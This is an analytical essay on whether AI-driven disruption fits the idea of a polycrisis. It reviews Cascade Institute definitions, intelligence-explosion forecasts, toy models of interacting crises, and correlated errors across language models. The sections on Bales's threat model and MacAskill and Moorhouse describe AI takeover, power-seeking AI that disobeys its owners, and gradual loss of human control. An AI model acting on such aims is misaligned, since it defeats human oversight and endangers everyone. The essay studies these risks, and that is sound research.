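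Marxists mostly theorize about what is to blame for crises. Even if they are right, we still need to explain how crises spread, which is the subject of the Cascade Institute's theory. Even the Marxist philosopher Kohei Saito told Prosser (2026), in *Marx in an Age of Breakdown*, that the concept of polycrisis is useful for registering how crises coincide and connect.

Sial's criticism is fair for many of the diagrams. An arrow from "war" to "energy prices" leaves out the government that cut off the gas and the companies that set the prices, both of which a law or a sanction could influence. "Capitalism" is less useful for explaining when crises happen, because it was as present in the calm years as in 2008. Whether several crises with one root cause should count as a polycrisis is a separate question, and an important one for AI.

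### Can anyone test it?

The objection that nobody can test the idea is harder to answer. The Cascade Institute's definition has a vague threshold of harm, and the number of crises depends on how the analyst divides the systems. An analyst could count the same price rises and bankruptcies of 2008 as separate crises in food, energy and the economy, or as a single crisis in one world market.

Some of the early critics were attacking a more apocalyptic idea than the one the institute now defends, because the definition has changed. An early version, which both Smith and Kluth quote, described three or more interacting *risks* that could cause a runaway and irreversible failure of natural and social systems, so the world could have met it before any crisis happened. The later version requires actual crises, though not necessarily three, and the damage can be reversible. It is also easier to check.

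The wording also makes the claim harder to disprove. The combined harm must be "different from, and usually greater than" the sum of the separate harms. Two crises that eased each other a little but still did great damage might qualify, because their combined harm would be different from the sum. Removing "different from" would make the claim easier to test.

It is also very easy to draw arrows between systems, even where no real link exists. Eight systems have 56 possible one-way links between them. Suppose none of these links were real, but each had a one in ten chance of looking convincing to an intelligent person looking for connections. The map would contain five or six false arrows on average. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of drawing no false arrows would be less than 1 percent.

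One reply is that a definition can't be true or false, so tests should target the claims that people make with it. Many of those claims are testable. Smith tested one of Tooze's arrows by pointing out that China hadn't joined the gas boycott, and the arrow failed. Researchers could also fix the boundaries and the threshold of harm before they look at a case, and ask several teams to draw the links independently. If the maps were very different, the differences would mostly reflect the teams' own choices. The available data on co-occurrence offer little support for the broader claim that crises increasingly coincide.

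Tooze instead accepts the charge. In *Polycrisis & the critique of capitalocentrism*, a reply to his Marxist critics from early 2025, he writes, "Polycrisis is underspecified. It is a weak theory." He values the word for that reason, because it reminds people how badly their inherited theories fit the present. That is a reasonable defence of a word meant to provoke thought, but the Cascade Institute can't use it, because the institute wants a research programme with valid measures and policies based on them.

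## If the problems share one driver, is it still a polycrisis?

The crises of 2008 and 2022 grew out of wars, debts, bad harvests and a virus, which arose separately and then affected one another. With AI, one technology might cause trouble in many systems within a few years. Whether that would be a polycrisis depends on whether the definition excludes problems with a single cause, and on whether those problems affect one another.

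### One driver, many challenges

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress in a decade. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI capability that begins when AI systems take over the research that produces better AI.

In early 2025, they estimated that better training was making AI models roughly ten times more efficient each year, while the computing power available to run them grew about 2.5-fold. Once AI systems can do research as well as people, these trends together would let the number of AI "researchers" grow 25-fold a year, compared with growth of about 4 percent a year in human research effort.

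Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers find the easy ideas first and often duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade, or nearly double every year. In their conservative case, effort grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade, which in their model is enough for more than 300 years' worth of progress. This case doesn't depend on AI improving itself in an accelerating loop. Such a loop would sustain itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled the software's performance, which they think is about as likely as not.

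The model treats research as thinking alone, but much of it also needs laboratories, trials and waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold. Their conservative case still easily exceeds that figure, but the figure is a guess. In a footnote, they concede that the case is no longer clear if extra researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel. They still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

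They call the results "grand challenges" and sort them under ten headings: AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, concentration of power, value lock-in, the treatment of AI agents and digital minds, space governance, new competitive pressures, disruption of public reasoning, abundance (mostly an opportunity), and challenges nobody has thought of yet.

A grand challenge need not be a crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse count a development as a grand challenge if the way people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand, even if it hurts no one soon. For example, one country could claim most of the solar system's resources without making any other country poorer in absolute terms. A dictatorship that used loyal AI to stay in power for centuries would be terrible but stable, so the Cascade Institute wouldn't count it as a crisis, just as it doesn't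 count slavery. A coup or an engineered pandemic would count as a crisis.

It is also doubtful that all these challenges come from the same advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that faster technological progress is "sufficient" for most of them, which doesn't mean it is necessary. They also describe an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots, and expect it to bring its own challenges. The table below roughly sorts some of their examples by what each seems to need.

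| What the problem needs | Examples |
|---|---|
| AI not much better than the systems of 2025 | Cheap propaganda, surveillance of dissidents, disputes over who is liable for an AI agent's actions |
| AI that does research or strategy better than people | AI takeover, new kinds of weapon, political manoeuvres that no human rival can match |
| Robots and factories that multiply quickly | Far larger nuclear arsenals, robot armies, a race for resources in space |

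Some challenges are hard to classify. AI would make engineered pathogens easier to build, but people could build them without it. Nobody knows what would make a machine conscious, or whether greater capability has anything to do with it. A takeover and a dictator's robot army require opposite kinds of AI, since a takeover needs systems that disobey their owners and the army needs systems that obey perfectly. Better methods of control would therefore make a takeover less likely but the army more dependable.

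If the problems need different levels of AI capability, the same driver will bring them on at different times, but the faster capability grows, the closer together they will arrive. Suppose one problem appears at a certain level of capability and another at eight times that level, which is three doublings later. If capability doubles every five years, the problems arrive 15 years apart, and a government may have dealt with the first before the second begins. If capability doubles every six months, they arrive 18 months apart, and the government may still be dealing with the first when the second begins.

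### What Tooze said about single causes

Tooze's 2022 column in the *Financial Times* seems to rule out a polycrisis with a single driver. Tooze wrote that people in the 1970s could still blame their worries on one thing, such as late capitalism or too little economic growth, and so could imagine one sweeping solution. He argued that the crises of the previous 15 years were so disorientating because it no longer seemed plausible to point to "a single cause and, by implication, a single fix". He also no longer found it plausible that a climactic crisis would lead to a resolution, as one could imagine in a world with one fundamental source of tension.

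Some accounts of advanced AI are Wagnerian in this sense. On a view that MacAskill and Moorhouse call "all or nothing", everything depends on whether people can align superintelligent AI, meaning make it act in line with human interests. They would lose control for good if they failed, but could use the AI to solve all their other problems if they succeeded.

Tooze's remark about causes in the column describes the years from about 2007 to 2022. When he explains what a polycrisis is, he says instead that the shocks are "disparate" and that they interact so that the whole is more overwhelming than the sum of the parts. Shocks with one cause can still be disparate. A bank run and a disputed election are very different events, whether or not AI helped to bring about both. Tooze doubted that there was only one cause, but he also complained that crisis-fighting rarely addresses "the underlying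 trends", so he had no objection to looking for deeper causes.

Tooze's later writing supports this reading up to a point. *Polycrisis revisited* (2025) reprints a 2023 passage in which he called the coincidence of shocks "not accidental but cumulative and endogenously self-amplifying". That claim about amplification could be true of shocks that share a driver. But he also valued the word "polycrisis" for conveying how unfamiliar the diversity of the shocks was, and a cluster that everyone could trace to AI would be less bewildering.

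By 2025 Tooze no longer thought that "polycrisis" suited the general state of the world, because so much now depended on particular people. "Netanyahu is not a pandemic," he wrote. A similar objection applies to AI, since a fairly small number of companies and governments decide how fast it advances. Calling AI a "driver" can make their decisions sound like events outside anyone's control.

Even if the problems share a single cause, that is a weak reason to expect a single fix. A writer for Quartz objected that neither a single cause nor a single fix had been plausible in the past. MacAskill and Moorhouse trace many challenges to one source but still reject the single fix. A small group that controlled powerful AI might seize a country before anyone had built a superintelligence that could prevent it. Some remedies would also be available only for a limited time. Before anyone knows who will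 win the race to superintelligence, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power to a 20 percent chance of having all of it. The winner would have no reason to agree to such a deal afterwards.

Other writers use the term "polycrisis" even when the crises share a single cause. Palley, for instance, identifies capitalism as the driving cause of the present crises and still calls them a polycrisis.

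### Where the Cascade Institute places AI

The Cascade Institute allows for shared causes in a polycrisis. Its researchers list common stresses among the ways crises become entangled. Ruling out shared causes would also exclude the main examples in the 2015 paper on synchronous failure, since Homer-Dixon and colleagues trace them to the same three long-term trends.

People who use the framework can easily mistake a shared cause for an interaction. For example, *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's bet on making batteries for electric cars, states firmly that interaction distinguishes a polycrisis from a mere accumulation of problems. It then lists shared stresses among the ways disturbances travel between systems. But a stress that affects two systems doesn't carry a disturbance from one to the other.

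Lawrence and colleagues are more careful in their 2025 report on global stresses, writing that crises in two systems may "coincide or interact" because the systems share a stress. The institute's definition of a polycrisis requires interaction, so crises with a shared driver can qualify, but only if they also interact.

In 2024, the institute's researchers placed AI in the information system alone, but the institute's view has since changed. Its September 2025 report divides the world into nine systems, with no separate system for information and with communication under infrastructure. The "propagation of artificial intelligence" is the last of the 14 global stresses it lists. According to Lawrence and colleagues, this stress originates in infrastructure and also strains the economy, world order, social order and governance, energy, and food. Climate heating, changing energy supply and ideological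 polarisation also reach six systems, and no stress on the list reaches more.

The reclassification makes it easier for AI-related crises to count as a polycrisis, even if nothing about AI itself has changed.

The count of six is also debatable. Lawrence and colleagues leave out climate, although they report that data centres could more than double their carbon emissions by 2030. They leave out health, although they mention AI-enabled bioterrorists and the automation of healthcare. They include food, because data centres need water that farmers also use. They also point out that the number of systems measures how broad a stress is but not how severe it is.

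The same report gives a reason to doubt that AI would ever be the only driver. Every system that AI strains is also under at least three other stresses, and the economy is under eleven. Lawrence and colleagues also think AI makes some of those stresses worse, including economic inequality and the rivalry between great powers. Suppose AI put many people out of work in a country with heavy debts and little trust in its government. An analyst would find at least three stresses and might struggle to say how much damage each caused. Tooze's remark about single causes would then not prevent us from calling the situation a polycrisis.

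### AI and the four properties of synchronous failure

Of the four properties that Homer-Dixon and colleagues expected in future crises, biophysical origins fit AI-driven disruption least well. Data centres need electricity and water, but AI could put people out of work or help someone seize a government without a shortage of either. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's account, the worst damage to nature would come late, when an industrial explosion could strip resources on a huge scale. If fusion plants ever produced half as much power as the sunlight that reaches Earth, their waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 25 degrees. Environmental damage would then be a result of the AI boom, whereas in 2015 Homer-Dixon and colleagues expected it to be a starting point for crises.

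This misfit weakens the paper's forecast more than the mechanism it proposes. Stress can exceed coping capacity in a court system or a labour market, as it can in a fishery. If a crisis of the kind MacAskill and Moorhouse fear happened, Homer-Dixon and colleagues might still be right about how it spread, although they would have been wrong about where it began.

In theory, AI does better on the number of systems affected, but a stress on six systems is not yet a crisis in any of them. Its geographical reach would depend on the problem. Lawrence and colleagues cite an International Labour Organization estimate that only one in four people work in occupations exposed to displacement by AI, so mass unemployment could be severe in some countries and barely visible in others. A pathogen designed with the help of AI could spread almost anywhere.

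Speed fits best, and perhaps too well, because even the stresses could build quickly. If technology advanced ten times as fast, some pressures that would have taken 30 years to build might build in three, leaving people much less time to notice and relieve them. It would also be harder to distinguish a stress from a trigger, because the release of one new AI model might be both part of a long trend and a sudden shock.

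### Three structures that look alike

Suppose several AI-related crises strike within a few years. They might share a driver, amplify one another, or compete for the attention of the same people. These cases can look almost identical to an observer, so an example with invented numbers helps to distinguish them.

In the first hypothetical case, a common driver is active in 20 percent of years. When it is active, a banking crisis and a political crisis each have a 50 percent chance of happening that year, and when it isn't, each has a 5 percent chance. Neither crisis affects the other.

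Over 1,000 years, the driver is active in 200, and both crises happen in 50 of those. In the other 800 years, both happen twice. That makes 52 years with both crises, or 5.2 percent. Each crisis happens in 14 percent of years, so if they were unrelated, they would coincide in about 2 percent (0.14 × 0.14). The shared driver makes double crises more than two and a half times as common without any amplification.

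The shared driver makes banking and political crises occur together, so someone who didn't know about it could easily conclude that banking crises cause political ones. A political crisis happens in 37 percent of years with a banking crisis and in only 10 percent of years without one. But in years when the driver is active, each crisis has a 50 percent chance and both happen 25 percent of the time, exactly what we would expect if the two were unrelated.

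If one crisis directly amplifies another, the two coincide more often than their separate chances would predict, even when the shared driver stays at a fixed level. Suppose that in years when the driver is active, a banking crisis has a 50 percent chance of happening and raises the chance of a political crisis from 50 to 80 percent. Both then happen in 40 percent of those years. Political crises happen in 65 percent of those years overall, so if the two were unrelated, they would coincide in only 32.5 percent (0.5 × 0.65).

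A shared driver can even hide dampening, so that two crises cluster although one makes the other less likely. Suppose that in active years a banking crisis instead lowers the chance of a political crisis from 50 to 30 percent, perhaps because it unites the parties behind a rescue. The two crises still coincide in 3.2 percent of all years, nearly twice the 1.7 percent we would expect if they were unrelated.

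Problems can also collide because the same people have to deal with them. Suppose a government has 10 units of attention, and three problems each need 4. The government can handle any two, but all three need 12 units, 2 more than it has, even though none of the problems has directly caused or worsened another. In the 2015 paper's terms, this is overload, with a ratio of stress to capacity of 1.2.

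If the unmet need did enough damage, this should probably count as a polycrisis. The government can handle each problem separately, so they do harm only in combination. The institute's researchers already count a war that distracts governments from climate policy as one crisis affecting another. The threshold makes such a case easy to miss, though, because a researcher who studied the three problems only in pairs would find no interaction.

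This structure may matter particularly for AI because technology could speed up much more than the people and institutions that have to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

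In the same three-problem example, acceleration can overload the government even if no single problem gets harder. Suppose problems that each need 4 units of attention arrive four years apart and take a year to handle. They never overlap. If they arrive ten times as fast and still take a year each, two or three are always open. About half the time there are three, and the government is overloaded.

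AI could also increase the capacity to respond, for example by giving officials better advice sooner. Raising capacity from 10 to 12 would remove the overload in the three-problem case. But MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that procurement rules and data privacy concerns could keep the best tools out of government at key moments. They also expect a society's performance on different challenges to be correlated, because a society that reasons well should handle all of them better. Failures could therefore cluster where institutions are weak, even if nobody is overloaded.

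### What evidence would tell them apart?

The three structures predict different things about what happens when one part of the situation changes.

| | Common driver | Direct amplification | Shared responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver stays at a fixed level | Crises coincide no more than chance predicts | Crises still coincide more than chance predicts | Problems coincide no more than chance predicts, but do more harm when they do |
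| Someone ends one crisis without touching the driver | The others continue as before | The crises it was feeding ease | The others ease if demand falls below capacity |
| An unrelated disaster occupies the same officials | Little changes | Little changes | The other problems get worse |

An unrelated disaster is the best test of whether problems are connected through a shared responder. Suppose an earthquake occupies a country's ministers and police for six months, and AI-assisted fraud does more damage during that time. The two may have nothing in common except the people who have to deal with them. Longer delays and growing backlogs would be further evidence of this connection, especially if hiring more staff reduced the harm.

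The order of events is useful but weak evidence that one problem amplifies another. If job losses cause mortgage defaults, the job losses should come first. But a common driver can produce the same order without any causal link between the two, if job losses appear at a lower level of AI capability than defaults do. The evidence is stronger if something unrelated to AI, such as a generous wage subsidy, prevents the job losses and the defaults then don't occur.

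Counting how often two crises happen together is not enough either, because one crisis can make another more harmful without making it more likely. Waves of cyberattacks might be just as common during a banking crisis as at any other time, but do far more damage because people are already nervous about their savings.

Holding the driver at a fixed level is difficult when it is measured crudely. Suppose there are two kinds of active years. In half of them AI advances very fast, and each crisis has an 80 percent chance. In the other half it advances more slowly, and each has a 20 percent chance. An analyst who recorded only whether the driver was active would see each crisis in 50 percent of active years and expect both in 25 percent, but would find both in 34 percent. Crude measurement accounts for the entire excess, which the analyst could mistake for amplification. Researchers could easily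 make this mistake with AI capability, because it has many levels and no agreed scale.

Researchers also won't have 1,000 years of data, only one history in which AI capability has risen along with many other things. Comparing countries and industries may help, because they adopt the same AI systems at different times, but early adopters may also differ in wealth or in the quality of their institutions. The remaining option is to trace particular links, for example by checking whether the people who stopped paying their mortgages had first lost their jobs to AI.

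## How could harms from AI amplify one another?

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) is the most direct answer to this question. Adam Bales, an Oxford philosopher, argues that AI could cause several harms that make one another worse and together lead to an existential catastrophe. He uses that term to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

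A threat model is a systematic account of one way things could go badly wrong. Bales compares his to NASA's work on how a space mission might fail, which NASA does without assuming that the mission will fail. He only wants to show that an AI polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve more study.

### What Bales assumes and claims

Bales makes three assumptions about the coming decades. Many governments, companies and other human institutions will hold power, so no single actor will be able to defy all the rest. Change will speed up, but people will still be able to follow it, at least with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions. AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals independently, will become common but not insatiable. The standard example of an insatiable agent is an imaginary AI that conquers the world to make ever more paperclips.

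These assumptions exclude the most familiar stories of AI catastrophe, in which one system suddenly overpowers everybody, so someone who finds those stories far-fetched can still accept Bales's starting point. He does, however, expect AI to become much more capable and to spread through the economy, armed forces and research.

His argument has three parts:

- HARMS: AI will cause several kinds of harm that it is natural and useful to consider separately.
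- INTERACTION: These harms will do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do in isolation.
- CATASTROPHE: The combined damage will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

HARMS is the easiest to defend. Bales discusses seven candidates: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. He includes the qualifier "natural and useful" because anyone could otherwise lengthen the list by counting disinformation on Monday and disinformation on Tuesday as separate harms. When he finished the paper in February 2025, he thought language models had only rudimentary skill at cyberattacks, a judgement that was soon out of date. In a letter published in August 2026, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system,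 warned G20 finance ministers about the effect of the most advanced models on cyber risk (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

INTERACTION resembles the Cascade Institute's requirement that crises be entangled, but is a little stricter, because the combined harm must be much greater than the sum of the separate harms. But Bales's harms need not be crises, so a slow fall in wages would count. His threshold for total damage is also far higher than the institute's.

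CATASTROPHE is weaker than it first appears because, as Bales acknowledges in a footnote, it doesn't require the interactions to make the difference between catastrophe and survival. If an engineered disease would have ended civilisation by itself, CATASTROPHE would still be true. Bales mostly discusses cases in which the interactions do matter.

### Four ways to weaken a society's response

Bales mentions a few links between particular harms. Hackers might release the knowledge needed to build weapons, and people alienated by inequality might be more open to disinformation. But he relies mainly on a general mechanism, in which some harms reduce society's capacity to respond to problems, which makes other harms worse.

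Seven harms have 42 possible one-way links between them. If the harms interact through society's capacity to respond, there are only 14 links to check, two for each harm: whether it weakens that capacity, and whether weaker capacity makes it worse. The drawback is that most of the case for interaction then depends on one mechanism.

Bales describes four ways in which harms from AI could amplify one another. In one, unemployment and inequality could undermine the social contract. He draws partly on Turchin's theory that when inequality rises, frustrated competitors for elite positions turn against the existing elite, with support from people who feel left behind, and the conflict weakens the state. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a related argument. But lost jobs may not weaken the state as reliably as Turchin's theory suggests, since such pressures took decades to build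 in Qing China and the consequences of past crises in his database were largely unpredictable.

AI harms could also exhaust the people and institutions that deal with them. If small groups could carry out serious cyberattacks or make biological weapons, governments would have to spend heavily on preventing attacks and repairing the damage. Covid-19 similarly left Britain's health system with little spare capacity at its peak. Repeated disasters can also tire people out until they become defeatist and stop making good use of the resources they still have. This is probably the best supported of the four mechanisms, because it assumes only that officials have limited time.

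A third possibility is that wealth protects elites from the damage. An accident that closes a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one, and riots matter less to someone in a gated community. The people with the most power to act might then be the last to notice a problem. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about the social contract, in which elites face coup attempts and so have reason to worry. Both could happen if elites ignore the problem until they become targets themselves. Gated communities also offer little protection against some of the harms on Bales's list, such as an engineered disease.

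Finally, disinformation could degrade public knowledge. People might believe false things, distrust reliable sources and split into groups that can't agree on what is happening, just when rapid change makes it hard to stay informed. Bales accepts that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far. Language models can also use their persuasive power to reduce false beliefs. As evidence of that power, Bales cites a study by Costello and colleagues, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*.

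An example with invented numbers shows how much this mechanism could matter. Suppose each of the seven harms does 1 unit of damage when society is at full capacity, and damage is inversely proportional to capacity. If each harm also reduces society's remaining capacity by 5 percent, each would do about 1.05 units of damage alone, for a total of 7.4. Together they reduce capacity to 70 percent of its original level and do 10 units of damage. The interaction increases total damage by more than a third, even though each harm reduces capacity only slightly.

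### Three routes to catastrophe

Bales admits that his account becomes speculative when he turns to CATASTROPHE. He also drops his three assumptions here, because he meant them to describe only how the story begins.

On the first route, power becomes extremely concentrated. The benefits of AI go to a few people, companies or countries, and autonomous weapons and surveillance help them keep control. Institutions might normally limit this concentration, for instance through laws against monopolies, but that would be harder in a society weakened by the other harms. Bales notes a possible contradiction, because he argues earlier that AI weakens states and here that it strengthens them. He suggests that some states could weaken while others gain strength, or that a weak state could suffer a coup and become a strong dictatorship.

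The second route is a loss of control that nobody intends. AI does more and more tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people, so groups that refuse to hand decisions over to it lose out to groups that don't. Eventually AI systems make most of the decisions that shape society. Many of these systems would serve the narrow interests of one company or country, and they might also pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as GDP, at the expense of human wellbeing. Bales recognises that this already happens to some extent, but he expects it to happen on a larger scale with AI, and with less influence from human preferences.

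The third route is a takeover by AI systems that seek power, a scenario that Bales's assumptions excluded at the start. Without defending the usual arguments for this scenario, he argues that a takeover would be easier in a society already in polycrisis. If a few rulers had given their AI systems great power, or if AI already ran most institutions, the systems would need less ability to seize the rest. The attempt would also be less risky, so even AI only mildly inclined to seek power might make it. A distracted and divided society would be slower to recognise the danger. Bales accepts that a polycrisis might also make people warier of AI, but doubts that this would outweigh the loss of capacity.

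In this last case, the polycrisis matters because it makes a different disaster more likely. This claim is modest and perhaps the most persuasive of the three, though it still depends on power-seeking AI. The first two routes could lead to catastrophe without a polycrisis, as Bales acknowledges for the second. For example, a company that owned the best AI might come to dominate the economy even in a calm, well-governed country.

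### What the argument leaves out

Bales sets aside the benefits of AI and any interactions that reduce harm, because he wants to understand the worst scenarios, where he expects the harmful effects to dominate. He mentions in his notes, for example, that AI might improve cyber defence and that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms.

Looking only at cases where harms amplify one another is a legitimate way to show that a danger is possible, but it doesn't show how often amplification happens. The comparison with NASA also suggests a higher standard, because engineers who study how a fault could spread also study the backup systems that should contain it.

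In the invented example, suppose AI also raised society's capacity by 40 percent, perhaps by helping officials detect attacks and plan for emergencies. The seven harms would still do over a third more damage together than separately, so INTERACTION would arguably still hold. But the total damage would fall from 10 units to 7.2, slightly less than the harms would have done separately without AI's help. The benefits that Bales omits are therefore a bigger problem for CATASTROPHE than for INTERACTION.

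Bales's assumption about pace rules out radical change over weeks, days or hours, which people couldn't follow at all. It might still allow the century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, if AI tools helped people keep up. But the four mechanisms would not work equally well at that speed. Exhaustion would get worse because emergencies would overlap more. The breakdown of the social contract might come too late to matter if frustrated elites need decades to organise.

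Plausibility is also a low standard for an argument with several steps. Suppose someone gave HARMS a probability of 80 percent, INTERACTION 40 percent if HARMS is true, and CATASTROPHE 10 percent if both are. The whole model would have a probability of 3.2 percent. When the outcome might be extinction, that is more than enough to justify research, which is all Bales asks for. But it would be a mistake to treat his conclusion as a forecast.

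### Slow damage and a sudden trigger

Bales describes the work of Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, as complementary to his own. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), later published in *Philosophical Studies*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

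In the decisive case, one system reaches into almost every part of society and grows stronger as it spreads. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each damage some parts of society, and the damage from one group of systems worsens the damage from another. Kasirzadeh argues that researchers should stop treating the social harms of AI as a separate subject from existential risk, because those harms could become existential.

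Her "perfect storm" scenario is called MISTER, which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos have made rational public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

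A cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI-driven manipulation had already made unstable. Economic collapse leads to riots, while years of disinformation leave people too suspicious of one another to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail in conditions they weren't built for. Governments are too busy with crises at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

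In the Cascade Institute's terms, the long build-up is a set of stresses and the cyberattack is the trigger. Kasirzadeh thus accounts for the timing of harms, which Bales mostly does not. Harms can interact even if they happen years apart, because the first leaves a weakness that makes the second more damaging. Fabricated videos in the 2030s might do limited damage when they appear and much more in 2040, when a government has to persuade a frightened population that its instructions are real.

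The scenario is less convincing as an illustration of small disruptions adding up. Kasirzadeh writes that in a fragile society a "modest perturbation" could start the collapse, but a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents isn't modest, and it might cause a disaster in a healthy society too. Losing 40 percent of jobs isn't a small disruption either. It would be better to test the idea with a small trigger and see whether the accumulated damage could turn it into a catastrophe.

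Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread fast, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered. She also accepts that researchers still need models of these feedbacks and data to validate them.

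### When one system can no longer correct another

A society has several ways to stop harm from spreading. Governments regulate markets, voters replace governments, and public opinion restrains both. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could weaken these protections or even turn them into ways of spreading harm.

One argument is that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to function. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI did most of this work, companies and states would have less reason to care what people want. Ordinary competition would be enough to replace people, even if no AI system rebelled.

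Kulveit and his co-authors give three reasons to doubt that the economy, state and culture would keep one another in check. One is that people can use the influence each has over the others to do harm as well as good. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. A company that grew rich by replacing its workers with AI could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that made further replacement easier.

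Attempts to correct one system with another can also backfire. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone with payments. This would relieve poverty, but citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. If the state later stopped serving them, they would no longer have the economic power they might have used to resist. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to citizens.

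Their remaining point is that similar incentives push people to replace human labour and judgement in every system. This is a common driver, which would operate even if the economy had no effect on politics. The other two points describe real interactions. The second is particularly useful because it shows that a link that reduces harm today can increase it later. A diagram that shows welfare payments reducing poverty, for example, should also account for any change in the balance of power between citizens and the state.

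This reversal is possible but not inevitable. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where a state gets its money. The process Kulveit and his co-authors describe may also be too gradual to count as a crisis in the Cascade Institute's sense. Their account therefore mainly explains how stresses amplify one another, and lacks the fast stage of synchronous failure.

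In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and his co-authors for using only feedbacks that make things worse. In their scenarios, he says, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. This is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh's graph of accumulating risk includes partial recoveries, and Kulveit and his co-authors discuss the possibility that social systems will correct one another. But neither scenario has much room for strikes, mass protests or elections that change a country's direction.

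Opposition to AI might slow its spread and reduce the harms on Bales's list, or lead to violent conflict that makes them harder to manage. Jedlička argues that the biggest disruptions may come from how people react to the expected arrival of very powerful AI, whether or not it arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank will fail can make it fail.

### From general mechanisms to particular paths

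Much of the literature on AI risk is more specific than these accounts, but it tends to follow one danger at a time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six dangers step by step from source to harm. The six include cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and gradual loss of control. Chin also criticizes researchers for often neglecting second-order effects, such as political instability that follows mass unemployment. Researchers who map each danger separately can easily miss such links.

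The think tank behind Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) held workshops on AI and biological, cyber, nuclear and military risks, which more than 300 people attended. It concluded that AI risk doesn't belong to any one of these fields, and arises from interactions between increasingly capable tools and the institutions that use them. Its model is a formula from national security:

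risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

AI may raise all three terms at once. It could help attackers do more, add opaque systems in which problems go unnoticed, and leave officials less time to respond. If each term rose by 50 percent, the risk, which is their product, would be about 3.4 times as high, so moderate changes could produce a large danger. But this is one driver acting on three parts of the same risk, and it doesn't yet show that a cyber crisis would make a nuclear crisis worse. Better defenses could also offset stronger attackers. If attackers became twice as capable while defenders halved the number of weaknesses, the risk would stay the same.

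The Federation of American Scientists identifies one way a vulnerability could become a threat. If people supervise a very powerful AI system badly, they may lose control of it, and the system becomes a source of danger. Shorter response times may create another. An AI-assisted cyberattack on a military network would be more dangerous if commanders also relied on AI that left them only minutes to decide, because they would have less time to identify the attacker. Both paths are plausible, but neither comes with a measurement of how strong the link is.

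### Many institutions, few models

Homer-Dixon and his co-authors worried that institutions around the world were becoming too alike and too closely connected. AI could make this worse if banks, hospitals and governments all relied on a few similar models. A mistake that would have affected one bank could then affect hundreds at once.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one would hope. They compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, although random choices would have matched only a third of the time. On a second set, with 349 models, wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices. Models from the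 same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions themselves. If one wrong answer is much more tempting than the others, people would also tend to choose it, so random guessing is too low a baseline. The clearest results are about using several models to catch one another's mistakes. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

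Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 leading models from 21 providers. On difficult mathematics, all the models in a group failed on the same question about 2.5 times as often as predicted by a statistical model that already allowed for correlated errors. A few faulty answer keys could explain part of this, because they would mark every model wrong on the same question. Even so, similarity between pairs of models seems to understate the chance that all of them will fail at once, and that chance is what matters most for a synchronous failure.

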